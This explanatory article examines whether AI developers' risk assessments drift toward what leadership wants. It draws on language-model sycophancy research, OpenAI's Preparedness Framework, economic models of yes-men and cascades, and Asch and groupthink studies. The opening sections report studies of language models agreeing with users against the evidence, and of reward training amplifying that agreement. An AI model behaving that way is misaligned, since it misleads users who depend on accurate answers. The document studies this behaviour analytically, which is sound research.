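# Collective sycophancy among AI developers and its effect on risk assessment

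## What sycophancy means in a model and what would count as it among developers

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers mostly study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, a model that would otherwise have answered C may answer B.

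Collective sycophancy applies the same idea to the people who build the models. It is the hypothesis that a group's stated judgements shift towards what those who control its pay, careers or resources want, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Here the group is people working at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and the judgements are about how dangerous those models are. These companies assess their own products, so such a bias would influence decisions about release. Collective sycophancy is not an established finding, no field of research goes by that name, and nobody has measured it directly inside an AI company.

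### Sycophancy in language models

Agreement is sometimes correct, as when a model confirms a sum that the user got right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. Its grading procedure establishes whether the user's claim is valid before assessing the model's response. The same order matters when judging whether a developer is being sycophantic, because the boss they agree with may be right.

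Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 11,587 prompts, including requests for everyday advice, accounts of quarrels and descriptions of plainly harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The models still sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. These models were of GPT-4o's generation, and their successors may score differently.

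The same team had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were about 25 percent more convinced they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. But participants trusted the sycophantic models more and rated their answers higher, which gives a company that tracks user satisfaction little reason to remove the trait.

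The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with how companies train models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and engineers then fine-tune it to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people comparing answers favour those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores.

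When does that make a model more sycophantic? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked it out for an idealised version of the training, in which each possible answer y ends up with

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β · r(y)).

Here r(y) is the reward score and β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose that the user has a fact wrong, and that before this stage the model went along with the error in a share p of its answers. For a gentle push, that share changes by roughly

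β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

The bracket sets the direction of the change, so if correction earns more reward than agreement, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. The factor p(1 − p) scales the effect of a given bias. It is 0.25 for a model that goes along with the user half the time and about 0.02 for one that does so in 2 percent of answers, so the same bias moves the second, more confident model about a thirteenth as far.

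To find out how often the bracket is positive, Shapira and colleagues took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then drew several replies from a language model and kept only the top-scoring one. As the number of draws increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest. OpenAI faced this problem publicly in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o whose reward had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts.

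Researchers disagree, though, about how much of the trait comes from human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after every stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human choices also favour agreement less than is usually assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets, and that this tendency was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The models Yang and colleagues tested are small, and the large companies do not publish their training data,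 so the balance may differ in commercial systems. Still, these findings seem to weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people rewarded flattery.

Part of the disagreement may come from lumping two behaviours together. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions with and without a one-line claim about the answer. Even models trained only on text prediction gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable speaker's, which is reasonable. But those early models largely kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version that had gone through later training dropped its answer more often, although the objection gives no reason. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later versions gave up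 firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the user's disagreement rather than a response to evidence.

### How a company judges the danger of its own model

A risk assessment is a developer's judgement of how likely and how severe a model's harms are, and whether the model can be released given those risks. Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules for what test results require particular safeguards or holding a model back. OpenAI's framework is a useful example because it states who appoints whom.

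OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Before release, staff run automated tests on the model, with score levels set in advance as warning signs, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as trials with human experts. The group considers the scores but does not have to follow them. OpenAI says the determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

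If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. At launch, the company publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the risks they revealed. The company may withhold details to protect intellectual property or safety.

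Most parties in this chain depend on those above them. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair to one-year terms, which it may renew. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group undertakes to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still mitigating severe risks. Only the board of directors is above leadership; its safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees may report suspected breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results.

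Outside experts take part when the company invites them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. They are more distant from leadership than employees are, but they still depend on the company for access.

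None of this shows that anyone gives in to pressure. Leadership can appoint frank people, and some of OpenAI's rules encourage caution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, requires the company to record why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. OpenAI also reports having treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out.

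Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July, saying that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

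### The analogy and where it breaks

A sycophantic model has learned from an approval signal (a rating or reward score) to agree with the user, and the resulting error is a false answer. Among developers, the approval signal would be the rewards that leadership and investors control, such as pay, promotion, shares, computing time for a favourite project, or another year on the advisory group. The learned behaviour would be a set of working habits, such as choosing the milder of two defensible phrases for an ambiguous result or continually putting off the test most likely to delay a launch. The resulting error would be a stated risk that the evidence does not support.

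That error would probably be to understate risk, since companies earn money by releasing models. But the direction depends on what the people in charge want to hear. Leaders who want their models to look formidable, or a funder that pays for warnings, could lead developers to overstate risk.

In the mathematics, a biased reward moves a model most when the model is undecided. By loose analogy, developers are more open to pressure when they make a holistic judgement on mixed test results than when a safeguard has plainly failed. The dispute over training also has a parallel in companies. If models pick up most of their sycophancy from the examples they imitate, it may be more useful to examine whom a company hires and what newcomers learn from colleagues than what it rewards.

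Developers differ from models in several ways that limit the parallel. They can knowingly write something they don't believe. They can also resign, which a model in training cannot do. If the fifty most worried people leave a company of a thousand, the average level of worry inside it falls even though nobody has changed their mind. Employers can threaten people with dismissal, the loss of shares or a lawsuit, and how one colleague is treated can silence a hundred others who were never threatened, whereas preference training works through the scores that a model's own answers receive. Developers also talk among themselves, and peers can come to agree without a boss asking them to, a process studied in research on groupthink.

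### A working test

For every kind of evidence about sycophancy, one can ask whether the stated assessment changes with the wishes of the powerful while the evidence for that assessment stays the same.

With models, researchers can answer this sort of question by experiment. Yao and colleagues changed only one line of a prompt. In one version, a professor who specialises in the topic said that the answer was B. In another, the professor was only "really hoping" that it was B. Only the first version gives the model expert evidence for B, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of evidence from the effect of a wish. A company could run an equivalent experiment by giving two matched groups of assessors the same test results and telling only one group that the chief executive hopes to launch next week. No AI company has published such an experiment.

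That leaves cases in which leadership's wishes changed but the evidence did not, or in which people paid by different organizations judged the same material. Clear examples are rare. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after saying earlier only that it might. But OpenAI had gathered more evidence in the meantime, and the new rating required stronger safeguards, so on the published account this looks like ordinary updating. An assessment that doesn't change is also hard to interpret, because the assessors may have resisted pressure or leadership's wishes may never have changed.

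A shift could occur in private belief, in stated opinion or in the decision. Suppose a tester thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a model's safeguards will fail. If she lowers her estimate to one in a hundred after a year among optimistic colleagues, with no new data, her private belief has shifted. If she still thinks one in ten but writes "low" in the report, only her stated opinion has shifted. If she writes one in ten and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the chief executive has overruled her assessment without changing it. That release may be reckless, but it is collective sycophancy only if the chief executive is yielding to someone else, such as investors. These cases need different remedies. Anonymity might free the tester to write what she thinks, but it would not correct a belief that has already shifted.

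Behavior that looks like sycophancy can have four other explanations. The most innocent is reasonable deference to expertise, as when a junior tester lowers her estimate because a senior colleague has seen twenty such results and knows which ones matter. This is deference rather than sycophancy if an equally expert person with no power over her would have changed her estimate as much. The two are hard to separate in a company because the people with the most authority often also have the most information.

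Selection is the effect of who joins, stays and gets funding. It can shift a group's average view a long way even when every member speaks honestly. Researchers can detect it by following the same people over time and finding that their views have not changed. A group shaped by selection can still produce a wrong assessment, but it needs a different remedy, because encouraging people to speak up achieves little if the dissenters have left.

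Legal secrecy is when confidentiality clauses, trade secrets or security concerns keep a worry out of public view, even though people inside the company have stated it plainly to each other. It shows up as a gap between internal and public documents. Outsiders usually see only the public ones, so they cannot tell from a mildly worded system card alone whether staff were kept from publishing a worry or never stated it plainly to each other.

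Sincere optimism is the hardest explanation to rule out. Many developers may have looked at the evidence and concluded that the risk is low, and would say so whatever their employer wanted. If so, they should say the same in an anonymous survey, after leaving, and in a job that rewarded alarm more than calm. Consistent answers across those settings would be evidence that they are not merely saying what pleases others. Such consistency would be weaker evidence against a shift in private belief, because someone whose views have drifted over years towards what suited an employer will also report them sincerely, and may keep them after leaving. Distinguishing that drift from optimism based on evidence would require a record of what the person thought before taking the job, compared with the evidence that came in afterwards.

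## Formal models of how deference and selection distort a group's estimate

Suppose five reviewers privately put the chance that a model's safeguards will fail at 2, 5, 8, 10 and 15 percent. Their average is 8 percent, and company rules forbid a release when the average is above 5. The chief executive would like to hear 1 percent. If each reviewer reports a number halfway between their own view and 1, the reports average 4.5 and the model is released. Now suppose the reviewers report their real views, but the two most worried have resigned. The other three average 5, so the model is still released. The average is also 5 if those two stay on the panel but give no estimate.

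The three averages are nearly the same, but the remedies differ. Keeping the chief executive's hopes secret would help if the panel shades its numbers. Requiring a written figure from every member would recover the missing estimates of 10 and 15, if the two silent reviewers answered honestly. Neither step helps when the worried reviewers have left. Individual records would distinguish the cases, because shading lowers even the calmest reviewer's figure, from 2 to 1.5, while the three reviewers who remain after the resignations report the same figures as before.

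The halfway reports might be sincere, but deference that is reasonable for each reviewer can still mislead the group. If the chief executive's 1 percent rests on separate evidence as good as any one reviewer's, a reviewer who hears it is right to move halfway. But averaging the five revised numbers then gives the chief executive's opinion half the total weight. Counting the six equally good opinions once each gives an average of 6.8 percent, at which the company would hold the model back.

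A larger panel would not fix the shading. Say the true risk is 8 percent and private estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, about as widely as in the example. Moving everyone halfway to 1 centres the reports on 4.5 and halves their scatter. For the panel's average,

expected squared error = (shared tilt)² + (variance of one report) / (number of reviewers).

The tilt here is 3.5 points, so the first term is 12.25 for a panel of any size. The second falls from 1.25 with five reviewers to 0.0125 with 500. If the errors follow a bell curve, adding reviewers who shade their estimates makes the wrong decision more likely. Five such reviewers have about a one-in-three chance of averaging above 5 and stopping the release by luck, but the chance falls to 8 percent with fifty and is practically nil with 500.

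### Pay that depends on the boss's opinion

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. The incentive comes from the firm's need to motivate effort, and it exists even if nobody enjoys flattery. It could lead an otherwise honest reviewer to shift an estimate toward a supervisor's view.

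*Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) summarises Prendergast's model, in which a firm wants an estimate of an unknown quantity and a worker can make the estimate more accurate by working harder. The worker earns a reward if the report is close enough to the manager's own estimate. This rule is sensible when the firm has no better way to judge the report, because the worker and manager are estimating the same quantity, and a careful worker's estimate will be close to the manager's more often than a lazy worker's. The rule goes wrong when the worker can pick up hints about what the manager thinks.

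A simplified version shows how much the hints matter. A tester has a measurement of the risk and has heard a rumour about the boss's estimate. Let *a* be the variance of the error in the tester's measurement, *b* the variance of the error in the boss's estimate, and *r* the variance of the error in the rumour as a guide to what the boss thinks. If the errors are independent and the tester knows nothing else, the right weight to put on the rumour is

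- a / (a + b + r) for a tester who wants the best estimate of the risk;
- (a + b) / (a + b + r) for a tester who wants the best guess at the boss's estimate.

The rest of the weight goes on the tester's own measurement. When the three variances are equal, the weight on the rumour is one third in the first case and two thirds in the second. A tester who measured 8 percent and heard that the boss's estimate is 1 percent would report 5.7 percent in the first case and 3.3 percent in the second, on opposite sides of the company's 5 percent threshold.

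If the tester hears no rumour, *r* is very large and both weights approach zero, so the tester can best match the boss by reporting the measurement honestly. If the boss announces the number, *r* is zero and the second weight is 1, so the tester repeats the boss's figure and has no reason to run the test. Between these extremes, a boss who knows that the tester is shading the report towards the boss's opinion can partly correct for this by subtracting that opinion. But the boss doesn't know exactly what the tester heard, so the tester's mistakes about the boss's opinion remain in the report, mixed with the evidence.

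Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Later economists disputed how hard the problem is to avoid. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a suitably designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found the same conformity among employees competing for promotion, but only when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. One of their remedies is to have a committee evaluate employees, which dilutes any one supervisor's opinion, though this would help less if the committee's members all wanted to hear the same thing.

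A more awkward objection is that bosses in the model should hide their opinions until the last moment, because announcing them destroys the incentive to investigate. Real bosses of yes-men usually make their views plain, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* points out. The post explains this by suggesting that bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them, and that even chief executives have to keep up appearances for investors. If so, conformity could run through a whole hierarchy without anyone at the top having designed it. Bosses can also have innocent reasons to speak up. De Bettignies and Zabojnik studied a worker who benefits only if the final estimate is close to the truth, and in that case the manager's information saves the worker from rediscovering it.

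Prendergast's model depends on the truth becoming known too late, if at all, for pay to be based on it. Conformity among AI developers should therefore be weakest on judgements that are soon tested, such as whether outsiders can break a safeguard within a week of launch. It should be strongest on judgements such as whether a model would meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, because a tester who gets that wrong may never find out.

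Prendergast's worker has no stake in the decision itself, whereas a tester who owns company shares may want the launch to go ahead. Economists usually analyse that situation with a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an informed sender wants a somewhat different action from the one the receiver would choose if fully informed. The sender's messages become less precise as their interests diverge, until the sender reports "low risk" whatever the evidence and the receiver rightly ignores the report. McEntire (2025), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, combines this model with Prendergast's and argues that the distortion is greater when the person who receives the information also evaluates the person who supplies it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in roughly that position, since it advises the leadership that appoints its members. The argument seems sound as theory, but McEntire illustrates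 it only with three organisations that failed, which cannot show how often the same arrangement works well.

### Copying people who might know better

A group can also settle on the wrong answer when every member wants only to be right. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 diners who arrive one at a time. All the diners know that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better restaurant, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second diner works out what the first one's tip must have been. It cancels her own, so she relies on the shared odds and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is every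 later diner. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information. In their simplest model, people choose in a fixed order between two options that start out equally likely to be right. Each person has an independent private signal and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

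Imagine reviewers declaring a model safe or unsafe in turn, each with a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. When the evidence is evenly balanced they follow their own signal, which is the rule Banerjee uses. The first two verdicts then reveal the first two signals. If they agree, the third reviewer faces two signals against at most one, and joins in regardless, as does everyone afterwards. If they disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. A pair is right together 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), wrong together 9 percent of the time and split 42 percent of the time, so the chance that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is

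0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5 percent.

Bikhchandani and colleagues instead have undecided people toss a coin. The second person's choice then reveals less, and the figure rises to 24.7 percent.

If 25 reviewers with the same signals voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be wrong only about 1.7 percent of the time. Five independent voters would be wrong 16.3 percent of the time, and a queue of any length, in which each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts, is barely more reliable than that. A cascade usually starts early, by the second verdict in 58 percent of cases and by the fourth in 82 percent. Twenty-five identical verdicts in a queue carry no more information than two signals that agree, though they look like overwhelming evidence from outside.

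The group errs because each person's choice affects what later people can learn. In the restaurant example, if the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have learned of it and chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. Sharing evidence also helps. In a comparison model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people see earlier signals rather than earlier choices, and a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes the group's choice.

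This makes a cascade less likely on a panel whose members all read the same test results, as OpenAI's reviewers do with its Capabilities Report. But a flaw in those tests misleads everyone at once, and the 25 signals are no longer independent. Cascades seem more plausible between companies. A developer that has seen two rivals release similar models may infer that the rivals found little danger, without having seen their unpublished tests.

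Cascades also break easily. The consensus rests on a lead of about two signals, so one contrary public result can be enough to make the next doubtful reviewer rely on their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishment, which withstands small shocks and can grow more robust the longer it lasts. If developers' confidence survived a series of worrying public results, a cascade would be a poor explanation for it.

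### Paying honest people who already agree

In both models so far, people report something other than what their own evidence suggests. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) uses a computer simulation to show how a funder can mislead a whole field even when every scientist in it is honest. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes and extends this simulation.

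In one model, twenty simulated scientists choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. They test whichever they believe is better, then update their beliefs from their own results and those of colleagues in their network. Their methods differ, for instance because of training or equipment, so the same treatment works better for some scientists than for others. A company funds the scientists whose methods tend to produce the results it wants, and the money lets them run more experiments. The funded scientists don't change their methods or hide anything, but their results make up a growing share of what everyone reads, and the community drifts away from the better treatment.

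Suppose the five reviewers are now independent researchers whose methods honestly give estimates of 2, 5, 8, 10 and 15 percent. A company pays the first two to publish six studies each, while the others manage only one each. The 15 published studies average 5 percent. All five researchers are still in the field and report what they found.

Holman and Bruner based their example on drugs for irregular heartbeat. Some researchers thought suppressing the irregularity would prevent heart attacks, and others doubted it. Companies could simply fund those who thought so, and thousands of patients died before the drugs' dangers became clear.

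The mechanism works only if scientists use different methods, the field rewards productivity, and the funder can choose whom it pays. The first condition is surprising because philosophers of science usually recommend varied methods to protect against bias. But if all five researchers had used a method that gave 8 percent, the company would have had nobody to pick. The second condition means that public money can worsen the bias, because an agency that awards grants on merit will also fund the company's researchers, who have published more. In the simulation, ignoring industry-funded work when judging merit countered the bias, but a real agency would need a reliable way to identify that work.

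Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how often each scientist's methods will give a favourable result, which no funder could know. In their own version, which runs for 400 rounds with 100 scientists, the company learns whom to fund by trial and error. The company could still disrupt the consensus, and when methods varied widely it could move the field to the opposite conclusion. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted the company. The field then usually reached the right answer, though more slowly, and in some runs it never fully agreed.

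The simulated scientists count every result equally. Real readers can discount a study because of who paid for it, so the simulations probably overstate how far a field would move. Regulation can also limit the effect. Beyermann argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that drug approval rules limit industrial selection by restricting the variety of methods. Standard safety tests for AI models might do the same by giving a company fewer methods to choose from. But an error in a compulsory test would affect every result, producing the shared tilt described at the start of this section, and adding laboratories would not average it out.

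This kind of selection could produce a funding effect without any sycophancy. It could also happen inside a company, when the company decides whom to hire and whose project gets computing time. In either case, each person's findings should lean the same way before and after they get the funding, job or computing time.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a model in which beliefs themselves change. In it, people get pleasure or dread from thinking about their future, and they can choose how to interpret and remember bad news that everyone has seen. Denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the rest. If colleagues ignore a danger, the danger grows, which makes the truth more painful to face and gives the next person a stronger reason to deny it. Employees whose savings are in company shares might be in that position.

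The four models would leave different traces:

| Model | In an anonymous survey | In one person's record over time | When a contrary result becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-men | Answers differ from signed reports | Reports move when the boss's known view changes | Reports barely move until the boss does |
| Cascade | Overall opinions match signed reports, but private evidence is mixed | The person joins whichever verdict took an early lead | The consensus may flip |
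| Industrial selection | Answers match published findings | Findings lean the same way before and after funding | The average moves slowly, because funded studies outnumber the new one |
| Collective denial | Answers match signed reports | Belief drifts as the person's stake grows | People explain the result away |

An anonymous survey therefore reliably detects only yes-men. Someone in a cascade sincerely thinks the majority is probably right, so to detect a cascade, the survey would have to ask people what their own evidence showed before they heard anyone else's view. The last two models are hard to tell apart without records from before people received the money or shares.

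Real organisations may have several of these problems at once. Suppose the two most worried reviewers have left the original panel and the remaining three shade their estimates halfway to 1 percent. The average is now 3 percent. If the company ends the shading, the average rises to 5 percent. If it instead brings back the two who left, and they shade their estimates like the rest, the average rises to 4.5 percent. With either fix alone, the company still releases the model. A company that tried only one fix and saw no change in the decision might wrongly conclude that it had never had the problem.

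## Laboratory experiments on conformity and groupthink

In the formal models, people conform because it benefits them or because others may know better. Psychologists have shown that some people will also give an answer they can see is wrong when the only consequence of answering correctly is standing out among strangers. Their experiments keep the evidence fixed and change what other people say about it. In most of them, the pressure comes from peers rather than from people who control pay and careers. The experiments closest to pressure from superiors gave a small group a leader who already favoured one answer.

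### Asch's line experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment presented to male college students as a test of visual judgement. Groups of seven to nine sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines on a card was as long as a line on another card. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging without pressure made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. All but one of the students in each group were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials they all chose the same wrong line, and the real subject, who sat near the end of the row, heard most of their answers before his turn.

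The 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8 percent of their answers on those 12 trials. About a quarter never gave way, some gave way almost every time, and most kept to whichever course they had started on.

Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right" and sincerely deferred to what looked like better information. Others went along even though they suspected an optical illusion or thought everyone was following the first speaker. A third group feared that disagreeing exposed some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. The experiment produced both changed beliefs and false reports, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the answers alone. Everyone who yielded also underestimated how often they had done so. If developers are similar, a survey that asks whether they have ever softened a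 judgement under pressure will produce figures that are too low.

The pressure to conform depended more on whether the majority was unanimous than on its size. Subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but majorities of up to 15 had hardly more effect than three. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when one planted student kept choosing a line even further off than the majority's. These results are one argument for appointing a devil's advocate, although an appointed critic may have less effect than a genuine dissenter.

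Asch also tested what happens when someone loses an ally. A partner answered correctly for six trials, then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. After the partner switched, the subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had faced the majority alone from the start. In another version, the partner left the room for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less. The parallel with a company is loose, but it suggests that a worried colleague who changes sides may do more to quieten the others than one who resigns.

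### Replications, and paying for the right answer

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 versions of the experiment, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants followed the wrong majority 29 percent of the time, or 25 percent in strict replications. The rate in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where surveys show that people put the group before the individual. Because conformity varies this much, there is no fixed human rate that can be applied to a company.

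Among the American experiments Bond and Smith compared, people conformed more when the wrong line was nearly the right length, and less when they saw the majority as outsiders, though neither pattern was clear in the full international sample. If these patterns hold for developers, colleagues' confidence would influence them more than outside critics' alarm, and most of all on close judgments. It made little difference whether the majority were friends or strangers. Conformity also didn't fall significantly when the majority couldn't learn the subject's answer, although it should have if people were only pretending to agree. But only 14 of the experiments kept the answer from the majority, so this is weak evidence that anonymity doesn't reduce conformity.

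More recent experiments still find the effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the experiment at the University of Bern with five planted students in each group. The 202 subjects in their analysis followed the majority on 33 percent of the critical trials when nothing depended on their answers. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Studies of independence and conformity*, lists a figure of 35.4 percent from Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019. The students there conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*.

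About half of the Bern students earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, on top of a 20-franc fee. This small payment reduced conformity by about a quarter, to a wrong-answer rate of 25 percent. Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, which have no correct answer. When the planted students said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of the subjects agreed, compared with 29 percent when the planted students disagreed. The average gap across five such questions was 38 percentage points. The subjects may rarely have thought about these questions before, and people with settled views might have conformed less.

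Payment can also increase conformity. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, 90 people took an eyewitness test alongside two planted participants who gave identical wrong answers. Some of the 90 could win $20 by scoring in the top 12 percent. When the test was easy, the prize cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent. When it was hard, people who could win the prize conformed more than those who couldn't. The groups were small, but in an online experiment with 391 people and trivia questions, participants who could earn up to $3 for a correct answer also chose the most popular answer more often.

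As in the cascade models, people who want to be right but can't work out the answer on their own have good reason to follow the majority. Judging whether a model would meaningfully help someone build a weapon is closer to the hard test than to the easy one. If a company only raised the rewards for accuracy, its assessors might therefore rely more on each other's judgments. All of these payments rewarded accuracy, whereas those in Prendergast's model reward agreement with a supervisor.

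### Janis's groupthink model

The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to explain how capable advisers came to support disastrous policies. In 1972 he published a theory of groupthink, his name for what happens when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides realistic appraisal of its options. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, set it out as a causal chain:

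- **Antecedents.** The group is close-knit and cut off from outside experts, its leader is directive, and it has no methodical way of searching for options. Its members are under stress, have low self-esteem and see little hope of finding anything better than what the leader already favours.
- **Symptoms.** Members feel invulnerable and morally in the right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and mistake silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.
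- **Defective decisions.** The group considers few options, looks for little information and reads it selectively. It doesn't examine the risks of its preferred choice.

Janis based his theory of groupthink on historical cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes how Janis compared four American failures (the lack of defences at Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up. He found like-minded members and outside threats in that case, and added both to his list of antecedents of groupthink.

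Janis's case studies were a reasonable way to develop a theory but a poor way to test it. He knew how the cases had ended when he picked them, and he used the same cases to draw up the list of symptoms and to support it. Without a wider sample of decisions, nobody could tell how often close-knit groups with forceful leaders decide well. In 1989, Clark McCauley re-examined eight of the cases and found that all eight groups were cohesive, including the two that had avoided groupthink, so cohesion couldn't explain the difference.

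Later studies of past decisions shifted attention from cohesion to leadership and procedure. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored ten cases from historians' accounts. Esser reports that faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to its members' striving for agreement, while cohesion was only weakly linked to it. *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) likewise traced faulty decisions to leadership style, established procedures and patterns of group behaviour. It found no such link for the group's homogeneity, which McCauley had counted among the best predictors. That disagreement matters for AI companies because their critics often suspect that hiring like-minded people causes bad judgement. However, historians usually know how a decision turned out before they describe how the group reached it, which can bias all of these scores.

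McCauley also judged that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had gone along publicly without being persuaded, while in four other cases the advisers had come to share the group's view. Paul 't Hart's 1990 study of the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials in Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold arms to Iran, describes something even closer to collective sycophancy. He argued that the group did not need team spirit, because its members' ties to the president produced "anticipatory compliance", meaning that they did what they thought he wanted. This is one scholar's interpretation of a single scandal, but it describes how subordinates could shift their judgements without being ordered to.

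### Groupthink in the laboratory

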